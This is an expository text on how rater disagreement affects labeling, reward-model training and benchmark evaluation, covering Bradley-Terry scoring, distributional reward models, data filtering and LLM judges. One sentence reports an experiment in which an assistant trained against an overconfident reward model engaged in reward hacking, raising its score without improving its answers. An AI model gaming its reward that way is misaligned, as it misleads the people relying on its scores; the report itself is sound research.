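Raters also settle differences in meetings. A model from game theory describes what can happen when each side mainly defends its own categories. All possible cases lie in a disc, which two people have each divided with a straight line. They must agree on a single line to replace both. One person chooses where the new line meets the top edge, and the other simultaneously chooses where it meets the bottom edge, each between the endpoints of the original lines. Each wants the new line to change as little of her own labeling as possible.

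If the original lines don't cross, the two people disagree only about where to put the cut-off, and whatever one gains the other loses. Neither has a reason to move the end she controls, so the common line runs from one person's starting point to the other's end point and divides the disputed strip between them. Who does better depends on how much of the edge each controls and on the shape of the strip, not on whose cut-off is more sensible.

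If the lines cross, a person who keeps her own end point protects her labels on one side of the crossing but puts those on the other side at risk. Both people therefore concede a little, and the common line misses the center of the disc. Some cases that both had put in the same category fall on the wrong side of that line.

When the lines cross at right angles in the center, each person disagrees with the common line on about 30% of the disc, compared with 25% if both had chosen the midpoint of their range. About 5% of the disc changes its label although neither person wanted that. If one line represents the seriousness of the legal problem and the other the user's distress, the relabeled cases might be conversations with a fairly serious problem and a fairly upset user, which A and B both called "sensitive" before the meeting and which are now labeled "not sensitive".

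The model assumes two categories and two people who fully know each other's lines. It also assumes that every case counts the same, each person controls one end, and neither changes her mind about what matters. The result for crossing lines further assumes that both pass through the center. Real raters can persuade each other or propose a third category, and the model is presented without evidence from real meetings. Still, it suggests that the team can easily check whether a meeting changed labels A and B had already agreed on, by mixing some of those conversations into the first batch afterward. It also suggests that someone with no stake in the old labels should set a disputed cut-off, and that raters with crossing criteria should discuss two separate questions instead of negotiating a single line.

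### Estimating categories from the labels

Statistical models offer another way to combine raters. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed one that is still in wide use. It assumes that every item has one true label, and that each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the chance of each answer for each true label. Raters' errors are independent once we know the truth. The probability that the true label is j is then proportional to

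p_j × π₁(j, a₁) × π₂(j, a₂) × …

Here p_j is the share of items with true label j, and π₁(j, a₁) is the chance that the first rater gives answer a₁ when the true label is j. Nobody knows the true labels, so the calculation starts from something like a majority vote, estimates each rater's error rates, uses them to improve the labels, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

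This works well when raters share a criterion and some are more careful than others. Suppose half of all conversations are sensitive, one rater is right 95% of the time, and two are right 70% of the time. If the careful rater labels a conversation sensitive and the other two don't, the odds that it is sensitive are 19 × (3/7)², or about 3.5 to 1. The model therefore assigns a 78% probability to the careful rater's label, even though the majority disagreed.

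Crossing criteria violate the assumption that each conversation has one true label. If three raters label the 100 conversations by A's criterion (legal matter) and two by B's (distress), the best-fitting solution treats A's labels as the truth. The model then estimates that the two B raters miss 60% of the sensitive conversations and wrongly mark 20% of the others. More data of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in these estimates. A team that dismissed the raters with the highest estimated error rates would lose everyone who notices distress.

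The error table still provides some evidence, because it separates missed items from added ones, as the two disagreement cells do. In the same setting, the strict rater C would miss 80% of the sensitive conversations but wrongly mark none.

Crowdclustering (Gomes et al., 2011) does not assume that each item has one true label. Each person sorts a small set of items into as many groups as she likes. The model places all the items in a space with several hidden dimensions and estimates each rater's weights on those dimensions, as well as her overall tendency to group items together. It then identifies small clusters that different raters combine into different larger categories. With enough sorts from raters like A and B, it should recover the four cells of the common refinement and show that one rater groups them by law and the other by distress.

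Free sorts provide a lot of data, because a rater who sorts 40 conversations judges 780 pairs. But the selections must overlap enough to connect the raters, and somebody has to examine and name the clusters. The method can also mislead in the opposite way to Dawid and Skene's. If several raters misread the guidelines in the same way, it may present their mistake as a legitimate distinction. It also can't show which distinctions matter for choosing a response.

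### Choosing between four remedies

The choice depends on what the labels are for and on what the double-labeled conversations show:

- **Coarsen** if the schemes share a boundary and the finer distinctions don't affect any decision. Housing and employment law can become "law". A's and B's labels share no boundary, so coarsening them would leave one category with everything in it.
- **Refine** if the distinction would change which response is better, raters can apply it reliably, and the team still has the conversations. Each old file then needs only the question its raters never answered.
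- **Keep both** if relabeling is impossible or too expensive, or if different users of the data need different readings. The labels stay in separate columns with the name of their scheme, and training treats them as partial labels.
- **Adjudicate** if raters share a criterion and differ over the cut-off, or if a policy requires one reading. The original answers should stay on file.

For the deposit project, the team should refine the labels, because B's raters never recorded whether there was a legal matter and A's never recorded whether the user was distressed. At half a minute per conversation and $15 an hour, answering the missing question costs about $1,250 for each file of 10,000. If that is too much, the team can fully label 300 conversations from each file for about $75 in total, use them to fill the crosswalk, and treat the remaining records as partial labels.

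## Training reward models on conflicting preferences

Even if both files were fully relabeled, A and B would still prefer different responses to the deposit conversation. A reward model has to turn their choices into a single score for each response, and the usual method treats every disagreement as noise.

### What a single score does to two readings

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that a rater prefers response a to response b:

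P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores. If they are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. As Fang and colleagues explain, using the formula amounts to assuming that a rater perceives each response's score plus a random error, and that the errors have the same distribution for every response. Under that assumption, a split vote can only mean that two responses are close in quality.

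Suppose the assistant writes three responses to the deposit conversation: a factual one, a supportive one and one that combines the two. Sixty per cent of raters see a legal question and rank the factual response first, the combined one second and the supportive one last. The other 40% see a person in distress and rank the responses in the reverse order.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry prediction |
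|---|---|---|
| Factual or combined | 60% | 57% |
| Combined or supportive | 60% | 57% |
| Factual or supportive | 60% | 63% |

The best-fitting scores are 0.27 for the factual response, 0 for the combined one and −0.27 for the supportive one. The factual response scores highest, although 40% of raters rank it last and none rank the combined response last.

Whether this is a bad result depends on how strongly the raters prefer some responses to others. If everyone values their favorite at 10, the combined response at 9 and their least favorite at 1, the factual response averages 6.4 and the combined response averages 9. If everyone instead values the combined response at 3, the factual response has the higher average. The raters would make the same choices in both cases, so the reward model would learn the same scores.

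*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as whether she noticed the law or the distress. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each response by its average win rate against the others.

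The proof has two steps. First, at the best-fitting scores, each response's total predicted wins must equal its actual wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Second, a response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any third response, and is predicted to beat the lower-scored one more than half the time. The scores must therefore rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates, which here are 60%, 50% and 40%. This holds exactly if raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response its own score.

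A Borda count also depends on which other responses are being compared. Suppose the team adds a clumsier version of the combined response, and every rater ranks it just below the original. The factual response still wins 60% of its comparisons. The combined response now wins 40% against the factual one, 60% against the supportive one and 100% against its clumsy copy. Its average of 67% puts it first, although no rater has changed her mind. A team could therefore change which reading its assistant favors by changing how it generates candidate responses.

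Later training magnifies even a gap as small as 0.27. Developers usually train the assistant to earn higher scores while penalizing it for drifting from its earlier behavior. With the standard form of this penalty, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the assistant ends up giving the factual response 93% of the time. A developer who instead generates all three and keeps the top-scoring one would select the factual response every time.

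### Six ways to train

A developer can do several things with a divided vote, and the options need different data.

| Option | Data it needs | Can it tell crossing criteria from noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | One verdict per pair | No |
| Soft labels | Several raters' choices per pair | No |
| Reward distributions | Graded choices or absolute ratings, preferably from several raters | Partly: they can flag a split but not explain it |
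| Rater or group as input | A code for each rater or group, and many judgements for each | Yes, if the choices are predictable |
| Latent groups | Several linked judgements per rater | Yes, though somebody has to interpret the groups |
| Recorded category as input | Each rater's reading of each conversation | Yes, for the distinctions the form asks about |

### Majority labels and soft labels

Majority labels make all three comparisons in the example unanimous, so training keeps widening the score gaps for as long as it runs. Soft labels keep the 60% and 40% shares. Training on them is equivalent to training on each rater's choice separately, and it produces the scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The scores would be the same if every rater chose at random, with a 60% chance of picking the factual response.

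In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested both methods by training reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and evaluating them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they measured how strongly the model favored the response it scored higher, from 0.5 (no preference) to 1. After training on MultiPref's majority labels, the model's preferences were about as strong on diverging pairs (about 0.80 on average) as on pairs where annotators agreed (about 0.79).

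Training on every annotator's label lowered the average for agreed pairs to 0.67, and for pairs that most annotators called a tie from 0.66 to 0.58. The model became less confident overall but no better at recognizing where people disagree. The researchers measured this ability with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. They treated a small gap in scores as the sign of a divisive pair. The model scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on all labels.

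A model that predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings from averaged or majority labels did slightly better on one measure. The gap between its scores for the two responses was smaller on diverging pairs (1.22 points on average) than on agreed pairs (1.57), but still much larger than on ties (0.86). Its AUROC was 0.488, no better than guessing.

Fang and colleagues compared majority and soft labels again in 2026, along with two kinds of reward distribution. The table shows how often 3-billion-parameter models picked the right response on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and on PPE-P, a test based on real human preferences.

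| Training method | MultiPref, tested on RewardBench | MultiPref, tested on PPE-P | HelpSteer3, tested on RewardBench | HelpSteer3, tested on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Distribution, comparisons only | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Distribution with two thresholds | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

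Soft labels beat majority labels in three of the four columns, mostly by small margins. The difference in confidence was clearer. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. On PPE-P, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels scored 0.295, which is worse than always answering 50%, while the one trained on soft labels scored 0.236. (With HelpSteer3, both scored above 0.25.)

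Overconfidence may also cause problems when a reward model is used to train an assistant. When Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref models to train a small assistant, the model trained on majority labels soon led to reward hacking, in which the assistant raised its score without improving its answers. However, they judged improvement with another reward model, not with people.

Soft labels are therefore a sensible default for a team that has several annotators' choices for each pair and no other data, although they don't show why the annotators disagreed, only how much.

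### Reward distributions

A reward model can predict an average score and a spread for each response instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on the annotators' graded choices. If the difference between two responses' scores is between −0.5 and 0.5, the model treats it as a tie. A larger difference, up to 1.5 in either direction, counts as a slight preference, and anything beyond that counts as a significant one.

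Suppose the average difference is 0. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. A single-score model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases, so it can't distinguish a pair that raters find about equal from one they strongly disagree about.

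On MultiPref, this model reached an AUROC of 0.615. On HelpSteer2, the best result was 0.648, from a model that predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings on the five-point scale. Both are gains of about 0.16 over the single-score models trained on majority labels. The MultiPref model predicted annotators' choices about as well as its single-score counterpart (66.4% against 66.3%), while the HelpSteer2 model was less accurate than its counterpart (65.9% against 68.3%).

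How the model learns the spread seems to matter. An earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of each preference, reached only 0.549 on MultiPref and predicted 53.3% of choices. It also assumes that a rater's judgements of the two responses are unrelated, so the graded answers may not explain the whole difference.

These are early results on small models, and they are imprecise. If significantly opposed preferences were as common in the MultiPref test set as in the full dataset, the test set would contain only about 55 such pairs, leaving each AUROC uncertain by about 0.08. Even the model that scored 0.648 would rate the agreed pair as more divisive in 35% of random comparisons between an agreed pair and an opposed one. Size alone doesn't seem to improve the score, since two larger single-score models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494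 and 0.400.

Fang and colleagues used their two thresholds, "acceptable" and "good", to fix the scale of the spread. Without them, the predicted average and spread were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information. Adding the thresholds weakened this correlation and raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 5 to 7 points over training the distribution on comparisons alone. Half of the threshold labels were enough for most of the gain.

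But these labels, which came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the table above, gave the reward model a stronger model's assessment of each response as well as a scale for the spread. No model in the comparison received those assessments without also predicting a spread, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from modeling disagreement. On PPE-P, the MultiPref model with thresholds did slightly worse than the one trained on plain soft labels.

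Knowing the spread does give the developer a new option. Fang and colleagues found that they could select better responses by scoring each one below its average, by an amount that grows with the spread. In the earlier example, the practical and sympathetic responses both have an average of 1, with spreads of 1 and 2. At the 20th percentile they score 0.16 and −0.68, so the developer would pick the practical one. This rule favors responses that few people dislike, which helps a combined response but hurts one that a minority badly needs.

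*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption of a bell curve. Its model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and computes the chance that one response gets a higher rating than the other:

P(a preferred to b) = sum over ratings s of p_a(s) × (probability that b is rated below s)

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the ratings follow a fixed, single-peaked shape. The new model can have two peaks, one for raters who love a response and one for those who reject it. The paper argues that this lets it represent disagreement, but its reported tests measure accuracy on standard benchmarks, not on divided votes. Adding "good", "normal" and "bad" labels to the training changed the average score by less than one point.

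A distribution with two peaks still doesn't show which raters are in each peak. Suppose 60% of raters give the factual response a 3 and the rest give it a 1, and the same people give the supportive response the opposite ratings. The formula treats the two ratings as independent, so it predicts that the factual response rates higher 36% of the time, the supportive one rates higher 16% of the time, and they tie 48% of the time. But there are no ties, because everyone who gives one response a 1 gives the other a 3. The model would show that both responses are divisive, but not that the same disagreement divides raters on both.

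### Why anonymous labels can't identify the groups

Many preference datasets store choices without a code that links one rater's answers. Such data can show only how often each response beats each of the others, and very different populations can produce the same win rates. In each of the three populations below, the factual response beats the combined one 60% of the time, and both beat the supportive one 60% of the time:

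- Two groups hold opposite rankings, as in the example above.
- Nobody has a settled ranking, and each rater picks the more factual response with a 60% chance every time.
- All six possible rankings occur. A third of raters rank the responses factual, combined, supportive, and the rest are spread evenly over the other five rankings.

Nobody in the first population ranks the combined response last, but 27% of raters in the third do. Whether anyone ranks it last therefore cannot be determined from these labels, and the combined response looked attractive because nobody did. Asking five anonymous raters about each pair instead of one would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. A program that sorts raters into latent groups would still return groups, but they would come from its built-in assumptions.

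This changes if the same rater compares the combined response first with the factual one and then with the supportive one, and the team can link her answers.

| Population (invented figures) | Picks the more factual response both times | Picks it once | Never picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite groups | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| No settled rankings | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| All six rankings | 33% | 53% | 13% |

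Two linked answers are enough to distinguish the opposite groups from the other two populations. Those two still look similar, but repeating items separates them. Raters with a settled ranking always repeat their choice if they make no mistakes, while raters without one repeat it only 52% of the time.

### Conditioning on the rater, the group or the category

Once the team has rater codes, it can give them to the reward model as an input. The model then learns a shared score and how each rater departs from it. The best test is how well it predicts choices that the team held back from training. If raters in the two opposite groups choose against their own group's ranking in 10% of comparisons, a single-score model can predict at most 58% of individual choices, while a model that uses rater codes can predict up to 90%. If the raters had no settled rankings, neither model could exceed 60%, however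 much data it had. A large improvement from adding rater codes means that raters differ in consistent ways, but it doesn't show whether they differ in criteria, weights or values.

This takes many judgements from each rater, and it doesn't work for a new user who has never rated anything. According to Fang and colleagues, some developers use demographic groups or other background information instead. But background explained very little of the variation in PluriHarms, and people from the same group can read a conversation differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalized reward models relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers decided what users disagreed about and how often. A method that recovers groups built into simulated data may not find the groups that exist in a real project.

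A model with latent groups sorts raters into a few types based on their choices, much as Verheyen and Storms did with their students. It starts from a rough split, fits a reward model to each group, estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group, and repeats. This takes less data per rater than fitting a separate score for each one. If two groups have opposite preferences and raters make mistakes on 20% of comparisons, going by the majority of each rater's choices on five relevant comparisons places 94% of raters in the correct group.

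But the groups could differ in how much they like long answers, so someone has to read the conversations on which they disagree. The method also assumes that each rater stays in the same group, but a rater might look for legal content in the deposit conversation and for distress in a message about a divorce.

Recording the category for each judgement handles that case. On the form from the section on label design, raters record what kind of help the user mainly needs, and the reward model can take their answer as an input. If raters who answered "practical steps" favor the more factual response 90% of the time, and those who answered "emotional support" favor it 10% of the time, the category explains the disagreement. If both groups favor it 60% of the time, the category doesn't explain the disagreement, and the team has to look for another cause.

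Descriptions of the responses can't replace this question. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models extra measurements of each response: length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. The best model's AUROC for telling chosen from rejected responses rose to 0.84, while all the text-only models had scored below 0.74. Such measurements help a model predict which response raters usually choose, but they are the same for A and B, so they can't explain why A and B choose differently.

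With the 90–10 splits, the fitted scores are 1.63, 0 and −1.63 for users who need practical steps, and −1.63, 0 and 1.63 for users who need emotional support. The developer still needs a way to tell which kind of help each user needs. The assistant could ask the user, or a second model could predict it from the conversation.

If neither is possible, the developer needs a rule for combining the two sets of scores. Averaging them with weights of 60% and 40% puts the factual response first again, at 0.33. Picking the response whose lower score is highest gives the combined one, at 0. This second rule compares scores across categories, so its apparent fairness depends on where each category's zero is set, which comparisons between responses don't determine. Adding 5 to every score in the practical category changes none of that category's predictions, but it changes the rule's result to the supportive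 response.

Asking raters whether each response is acceptable solves this problem, because the team can set zero at the point where raters find a response just acceptable. If both groups accept the combined response and each rejects the other's favorite, the combined one wins. Chua and colleagues' "hidden consensus" consists of responses like this one.

### The case for cleaning disagreement away

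All of this takes more effort than deleting the judgements that don't fit, and deleting them can work very well. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People checked a small part by hand, using search engines and other tools, and the team trained a "gold" reward model on their verdicts. One of the automatic filters then kept a pair only if its label matched the verdicts of the gold model and at least one other automatic judge. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the remaining pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

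The gain depended on curation as well as quantity. In a trial with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while scores kept rising as curated pairs were added. The researchers also used the discarded pairs, after swapping the chosen and rejected responses. This raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong by the standard of these benchmarks.

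Opposed labels could also make the reward model worse. If A's and B's choices cancel out on substance, the only consistent signal the model can learn is something both of them mildly like, such as a longer answer. Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with this. On the hardest part of a test of whether style distracts a model from substance, their model scored 86.5%, compared with 54.0% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. But they changed much more than the number of opposed pairs, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing disagreement.

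A reward model can rely mainly on superficial cues even when its labels don't conflict. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained a model on pairs of better and worse legal answers that often differed in length. Accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When they rewrote answers so that the lengths matched more closely, accuracy reached 81.8%. A team whose reward model relies on length should try matching answer lengths before attributing the problem to its raters.

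The same study suggests that disputes over labels often don't matter for training. Four language models judged 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and a fixed rule then turned the labels into preferences. When the retrieved documents contained the answer, the rule compared two responses first on whether they attempted an answer, then on faithfulness to the documents, then on correctness and finally on completeness. The first criterion on which the responses differed decided the preference. When the documents didn't contain the answer, the response that declined to answer was preferred.

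Replacing the main judge's labels with those of the other judges left 91.7% of the preferences unchanged and reversed 1.2%. The rest presumably became ties. Much of this stability comes from ranking faithfulness above completeness, since a disagreement about completeness doesn't affect the preference when one response is more faithful than the other. The rule also discarded ties, which left 1,220 preferences from 3,600 comparisons.

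But all four judges worked under the same order of criteria, and A and B disagree about that order. Even if every judge agreed on every label, the practical response to the deposit conversation would be preferred if legal help came first, and the sympathetic response if distress did. The 91.7% therefore shows that a team with settled priorities can tolerate some disagreement about labels, but not how much would change under different priorities. Franzone and colleagues note that other rules could balance the criteria differently, and that agreement among language models can't replace a check by legal experts.

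The Skywork evidence has a similar limit. The researchers used all the pairs that people originally labeled in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. Most of the labels that went through the large-scale filters came from machines, so rejecting a label usually didn't discard a person's judgment. The benchmarks also give each pair one right answer, which favors a model trained on one consistent reading.

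One of those benchmarks does use real human choices, and the 8-billion-parameter model predicted 77.3% of them correctly. If every pair had split 60–40, no single score could have predicted more than 60% of individual choices. So people largely agree on many conversations, and a cleaned dataset works well for those.

The deposit conversation is one of the others. A gold model trained on the 60–40 population would score the factual response higher, so the filter would remove the choices of every rater who thought the person was in distress. Swapping the labels on the rejected pairs would count those raters' choices as votes for the response they had voted against. The dataset would go from a 60–40 split to unanimous, and scores would improve on every benchmark built on the majority's reading.

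Cleaning is right for slips, factual errors and answers from people with no opinion, such as the scores for greetings that Ghafouri and colleagues found. But errors contributed to only a minority of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. A team can check what its filter removes by counting the rejected judgements for each rater. If the filter rejects 40% of judgements overall and each rater loses about 40%, it is probably removing noise. If 60% of raters lose almost nothing and the others lose almost everything, it is removing one group's interpretation, and the team should keep those judgements and train on them separately.

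## Evaluating models when the reference labels conflict

A benchmark usually scores a model by accuracy, the share of items on which its answer matches a reference label. The reference label is often the majority answer of a few raters. If those raters sort items by different criteria, accuracy mostly measures how often the model agrees with the more popular criterion.

### When a defensible answer counts as wrong

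Suppose that, in the batch of 100 conversations, three of five raters mark legal matters as "sensitive", as A does, and the other two mark distress, as B does. The majority label is then A's label on every conversation. A classifier that reproduces B's labels perfectly scores 60% against the majority labels, ten points more than a program that never marks anything. If one of the three had read the word as B does, the same classifier would score 100%.

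Many benchmarks use different raters for each item. Suppose each conversation gets three raters, drawn at random from a pool in which 60% follow A and 40% follow B. On the 40 contested conversations, the majority label follows A's reading about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A classifier with A's labels matches the majority label on the 60 uncontested conversations and on about 26 of the contested ones, so it scores 86%. B's classifier scores 74%. No classifier that sees only the conversation can expect to beat 86%, but someone reading that score would think the model gets one conversation in seven wrong.

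### Model judges name a winner where people disagree

Many benchmarks for open-ended responses use a language model as a judge, which compares two responses and names a winner or declares a tie. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues ran a judge with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark on pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which they had the individual human judgements. They argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie where people are likely to diverge.

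| Human judgements | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significantly prefer opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed overall, but not when their preferences were most strongly opposed.

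If 60% of people prefer one response, a judge that picks it correctly identifies the majority preference, though a tie would also be reasonable. But when a benchmark adds up the verdicts, that 60–40 split counts as a full win. A system that follows a consistent policy for divided cases, such as asking for clarification, can lose every time.

The judge favored some policies over others. In diverging pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Among pairs of refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons against those that didn't, while refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22%. On a separate set of ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.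 A single-turn benchmark ends before the user can answer, so the judge's score can't reflect what the clarification would have achieved.

Suppose two systems are equally good, but one asks for clarification on 10 of 100 prompts, and users would split evenly over whether they like that. If the judge prefers the direct answer all ten times, the system that asks gets a win rate of 45% instead of 50%.

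To find such prompts in an existing benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used their reward model that predicts how annotators would distribute their ratings from 1 to 5. For each response, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. A response with a 30% chance of each gets 0.09, while one with a 2% chance of a 1 and a 60% chance of a 5 gets 0.012. They averaged this product over five leading systems' responses to each prompt in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages.

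Twenty-one of the 50 prompts involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight involved an underspecified request. In six of those, a system asked for clarification, and the system that asked lost in five. These counts are small, and without a matching count for the rest of WildBench, we can't tell how much better the method is than picking prompts at random. The product can also be high because the reward model's estimate of a response's quality is uncertain, even if people would agree about that quality.

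Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks keep only items on which people largely agree. This prevents unfair losses, but it also removes the items that distinguish one policy from another. If we drop the 40 contested conversations from the batch, A's and B's classifiers both score 100%, and a team can't tell from the benchmark which one it is about to deploy. Scoring the contested items separately would keep that information.

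### Choosing a judge by single answers or by response sets

Teams normally choose a model judge by checking which candidate agrees most often with human raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* how this can select the wrong judge. The problem arises when a form makes raters give one answer even though they consider more than one reasonable, a situation the paper calls indeterminacy.

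Suppose raters answer whether each of 100 responses to distressed users is dismissive. Sixty clearly aren't and 20 clearly are. For the other 20, the raters consider both answers reasonable but choose "no" if they can give only one. Two judges match the raters on the 80 clear responses.

| Rater or judge (invented figures) | Single answer on the 20 doubtful responses | Response set on those 20 | Agreement on single answers | Agreement on response sets |
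|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | No | Yes and no | | |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes and no | 80% | 100% |
| Judge 2 | No | No | 100% | 80% |

If the team wants to hold back every response that people could reasonably find dismissive, it needs to catch 40, based on the raters' response sets. Judge 1 catches them all, while Judge 2 catches only 20 and would lead the team to report half the true rate. Judge 2 looks perfect when scored on single answers, and Judge 1 looks worse there only because it resolves doubt in the other direction.

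Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by having eight commercial models act as judges on 11 rating tasks, including fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Each model gave single answers and response sets, ten times per item. They then estimated how often a judge that answers "no" would also accept "yes". For the human raters in the example above, this rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 10% to 53% across the models.

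The datasets held only single answers from people, so the researchers simulated human response sets, using rates in the range they had found for the models. They then used each agreement measure to select a judge and compared it with the judge that did best at filtering content or at estimating how common a property is. Selecting by raw agreement or kappa gave poorer judges even when the simulated raters rarely had a second answer in mind, and the gap widened as second answers became more common. Selecting by a measure that compares the share of people who accept each answer with the judge's share gave better judges at every rate.

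On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one measure of agreement with the human labels, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend four steps, depending on what a team can still change:

- Tell raters what to do when more than one answer is reasonable, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie".
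- If that isn't possible, collect response sets and measure agreement on them.
- If the labels already exist as single answers, collect both kinds for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets.
- If only single answers are available, compare the whole distribution of human answers with the judge's.

For the last step they suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, weighted by the human distribution. If people split evenly and the judge puts 99% on "yes", this divergence is 1.61 and keeps growing as the judge becomes more certain. Weighted by the judge's distribution instead, it is 0.64 and can't exceed 0.69, so it barely penalizes the judge for ignoring half the raters.

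The human response sets were simulated, so the experiments can't show how often real teams choose the wrong judge. The method also assumes that all raters turn a response set into a single answer in the same way. A panel in which some people say "yes" when in doubt and others say "no" would violate this assumption. Variation between a judge's ten answers also doesn't prove that it considers several answers reasonable. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that model judges score inconsistently when they rate the same material again, so some of the variation is presumably noise.

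### Scoring the same systems in different ways

Changing the scoring rule can change which system wins, even with the same labels. Suppose 60% of raters label the 100 conversations as A does and 40% as B does. The team tests a classifier that reproduces A's labels, one that reproduces B's, one that marks any conversation involving a legal matter or distress, one that marks only conversations involving both, and one that marks nothing.

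| System (invented figures) | Accuracy against the majority | Accuracy against B's group | Score with the worse-served group | Distance to label shares (lower is better) | Response-set credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's labels | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0.32 | 100% |
| B's labels | 60% | 100% | 60% | 0.48 | 90% |
| Marks either | 90% | 70% | 70% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Marks only both | 70% | 90% | 70% | 0.44 | 100% |
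| Marks nothing | 50% | 70% | 50% | 0.84 | 80% |

Accuracy against the majority label is the right measure if the majority's interpretation matches the team's policy. Even then, it is safer to use labels from raters trained in that policy than to assume that the majority follows it.

The distance column compares each system's answer with the share of raters who gave each label. For a calm legal question, 60% of raters say "sensitive" and 40% say "not sensitive". A system that answers "sensitive" with certainty is off by 0.4 on each label, which adds up to a Manhattan distance of 0.8. A system that predicts the 60–40 split scores 0. For systems that give only firm answers, the average distance is twice the average error over all raters, so it still favors the larger group. The distance is more informative when a system can predict shares.

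Cross-entropy, an older way to compare a prediction with label shares, averages the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to each rater's answer. If raters split 60–40 and the system predicts exactly that, it scores 0.67. If all raters agree and the system gives their answer only 60%, it scores 0.51, which is lower and therefore counts as better, although the prediction is worse. Manhattan distance ranks the two predictions correctly, with scores of 0 and 0.8. Cross-entropy is also infinite if the system gives one answer 100% and even one rater disagrees, so one rater's mistake can make a system's average infinite.

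Separate scores for each group of raters show which group a system serves badly. A's and B's classifiers each disagree with one group on 40% of conversations, while the two compromises disagree with each group on at most 30%. Computing these scores requires rater codes, so that raters can be grouped by how they answered. A system given the rater's identity as input could score 100% with both groups.

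For the last column, suppose everyone accepts either label for the 30 calm legal conversations. For the 10 that involve only distress, A's group accepts only "not sensitive" and B's group only "sensitive". An answer earns credit if most raters accept it. Either label therefore earns credit on the calm legal conversations, which raises B's classifier from 60% to 90%, but also raises the program that marks nothing from 50% to 80%. A team that scores against response sets should therefore also report a trivial system's score.

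### Results from the 2025 shared task

Researchers have compared systems using labels that preserve disagreement between raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the third round of a public competition on learning with disagreements. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict how labels were distributed over raters, and the other was to predict each rater's own answer. None of the datasets contains preferences between AI responses, but the scoring problems are the same.

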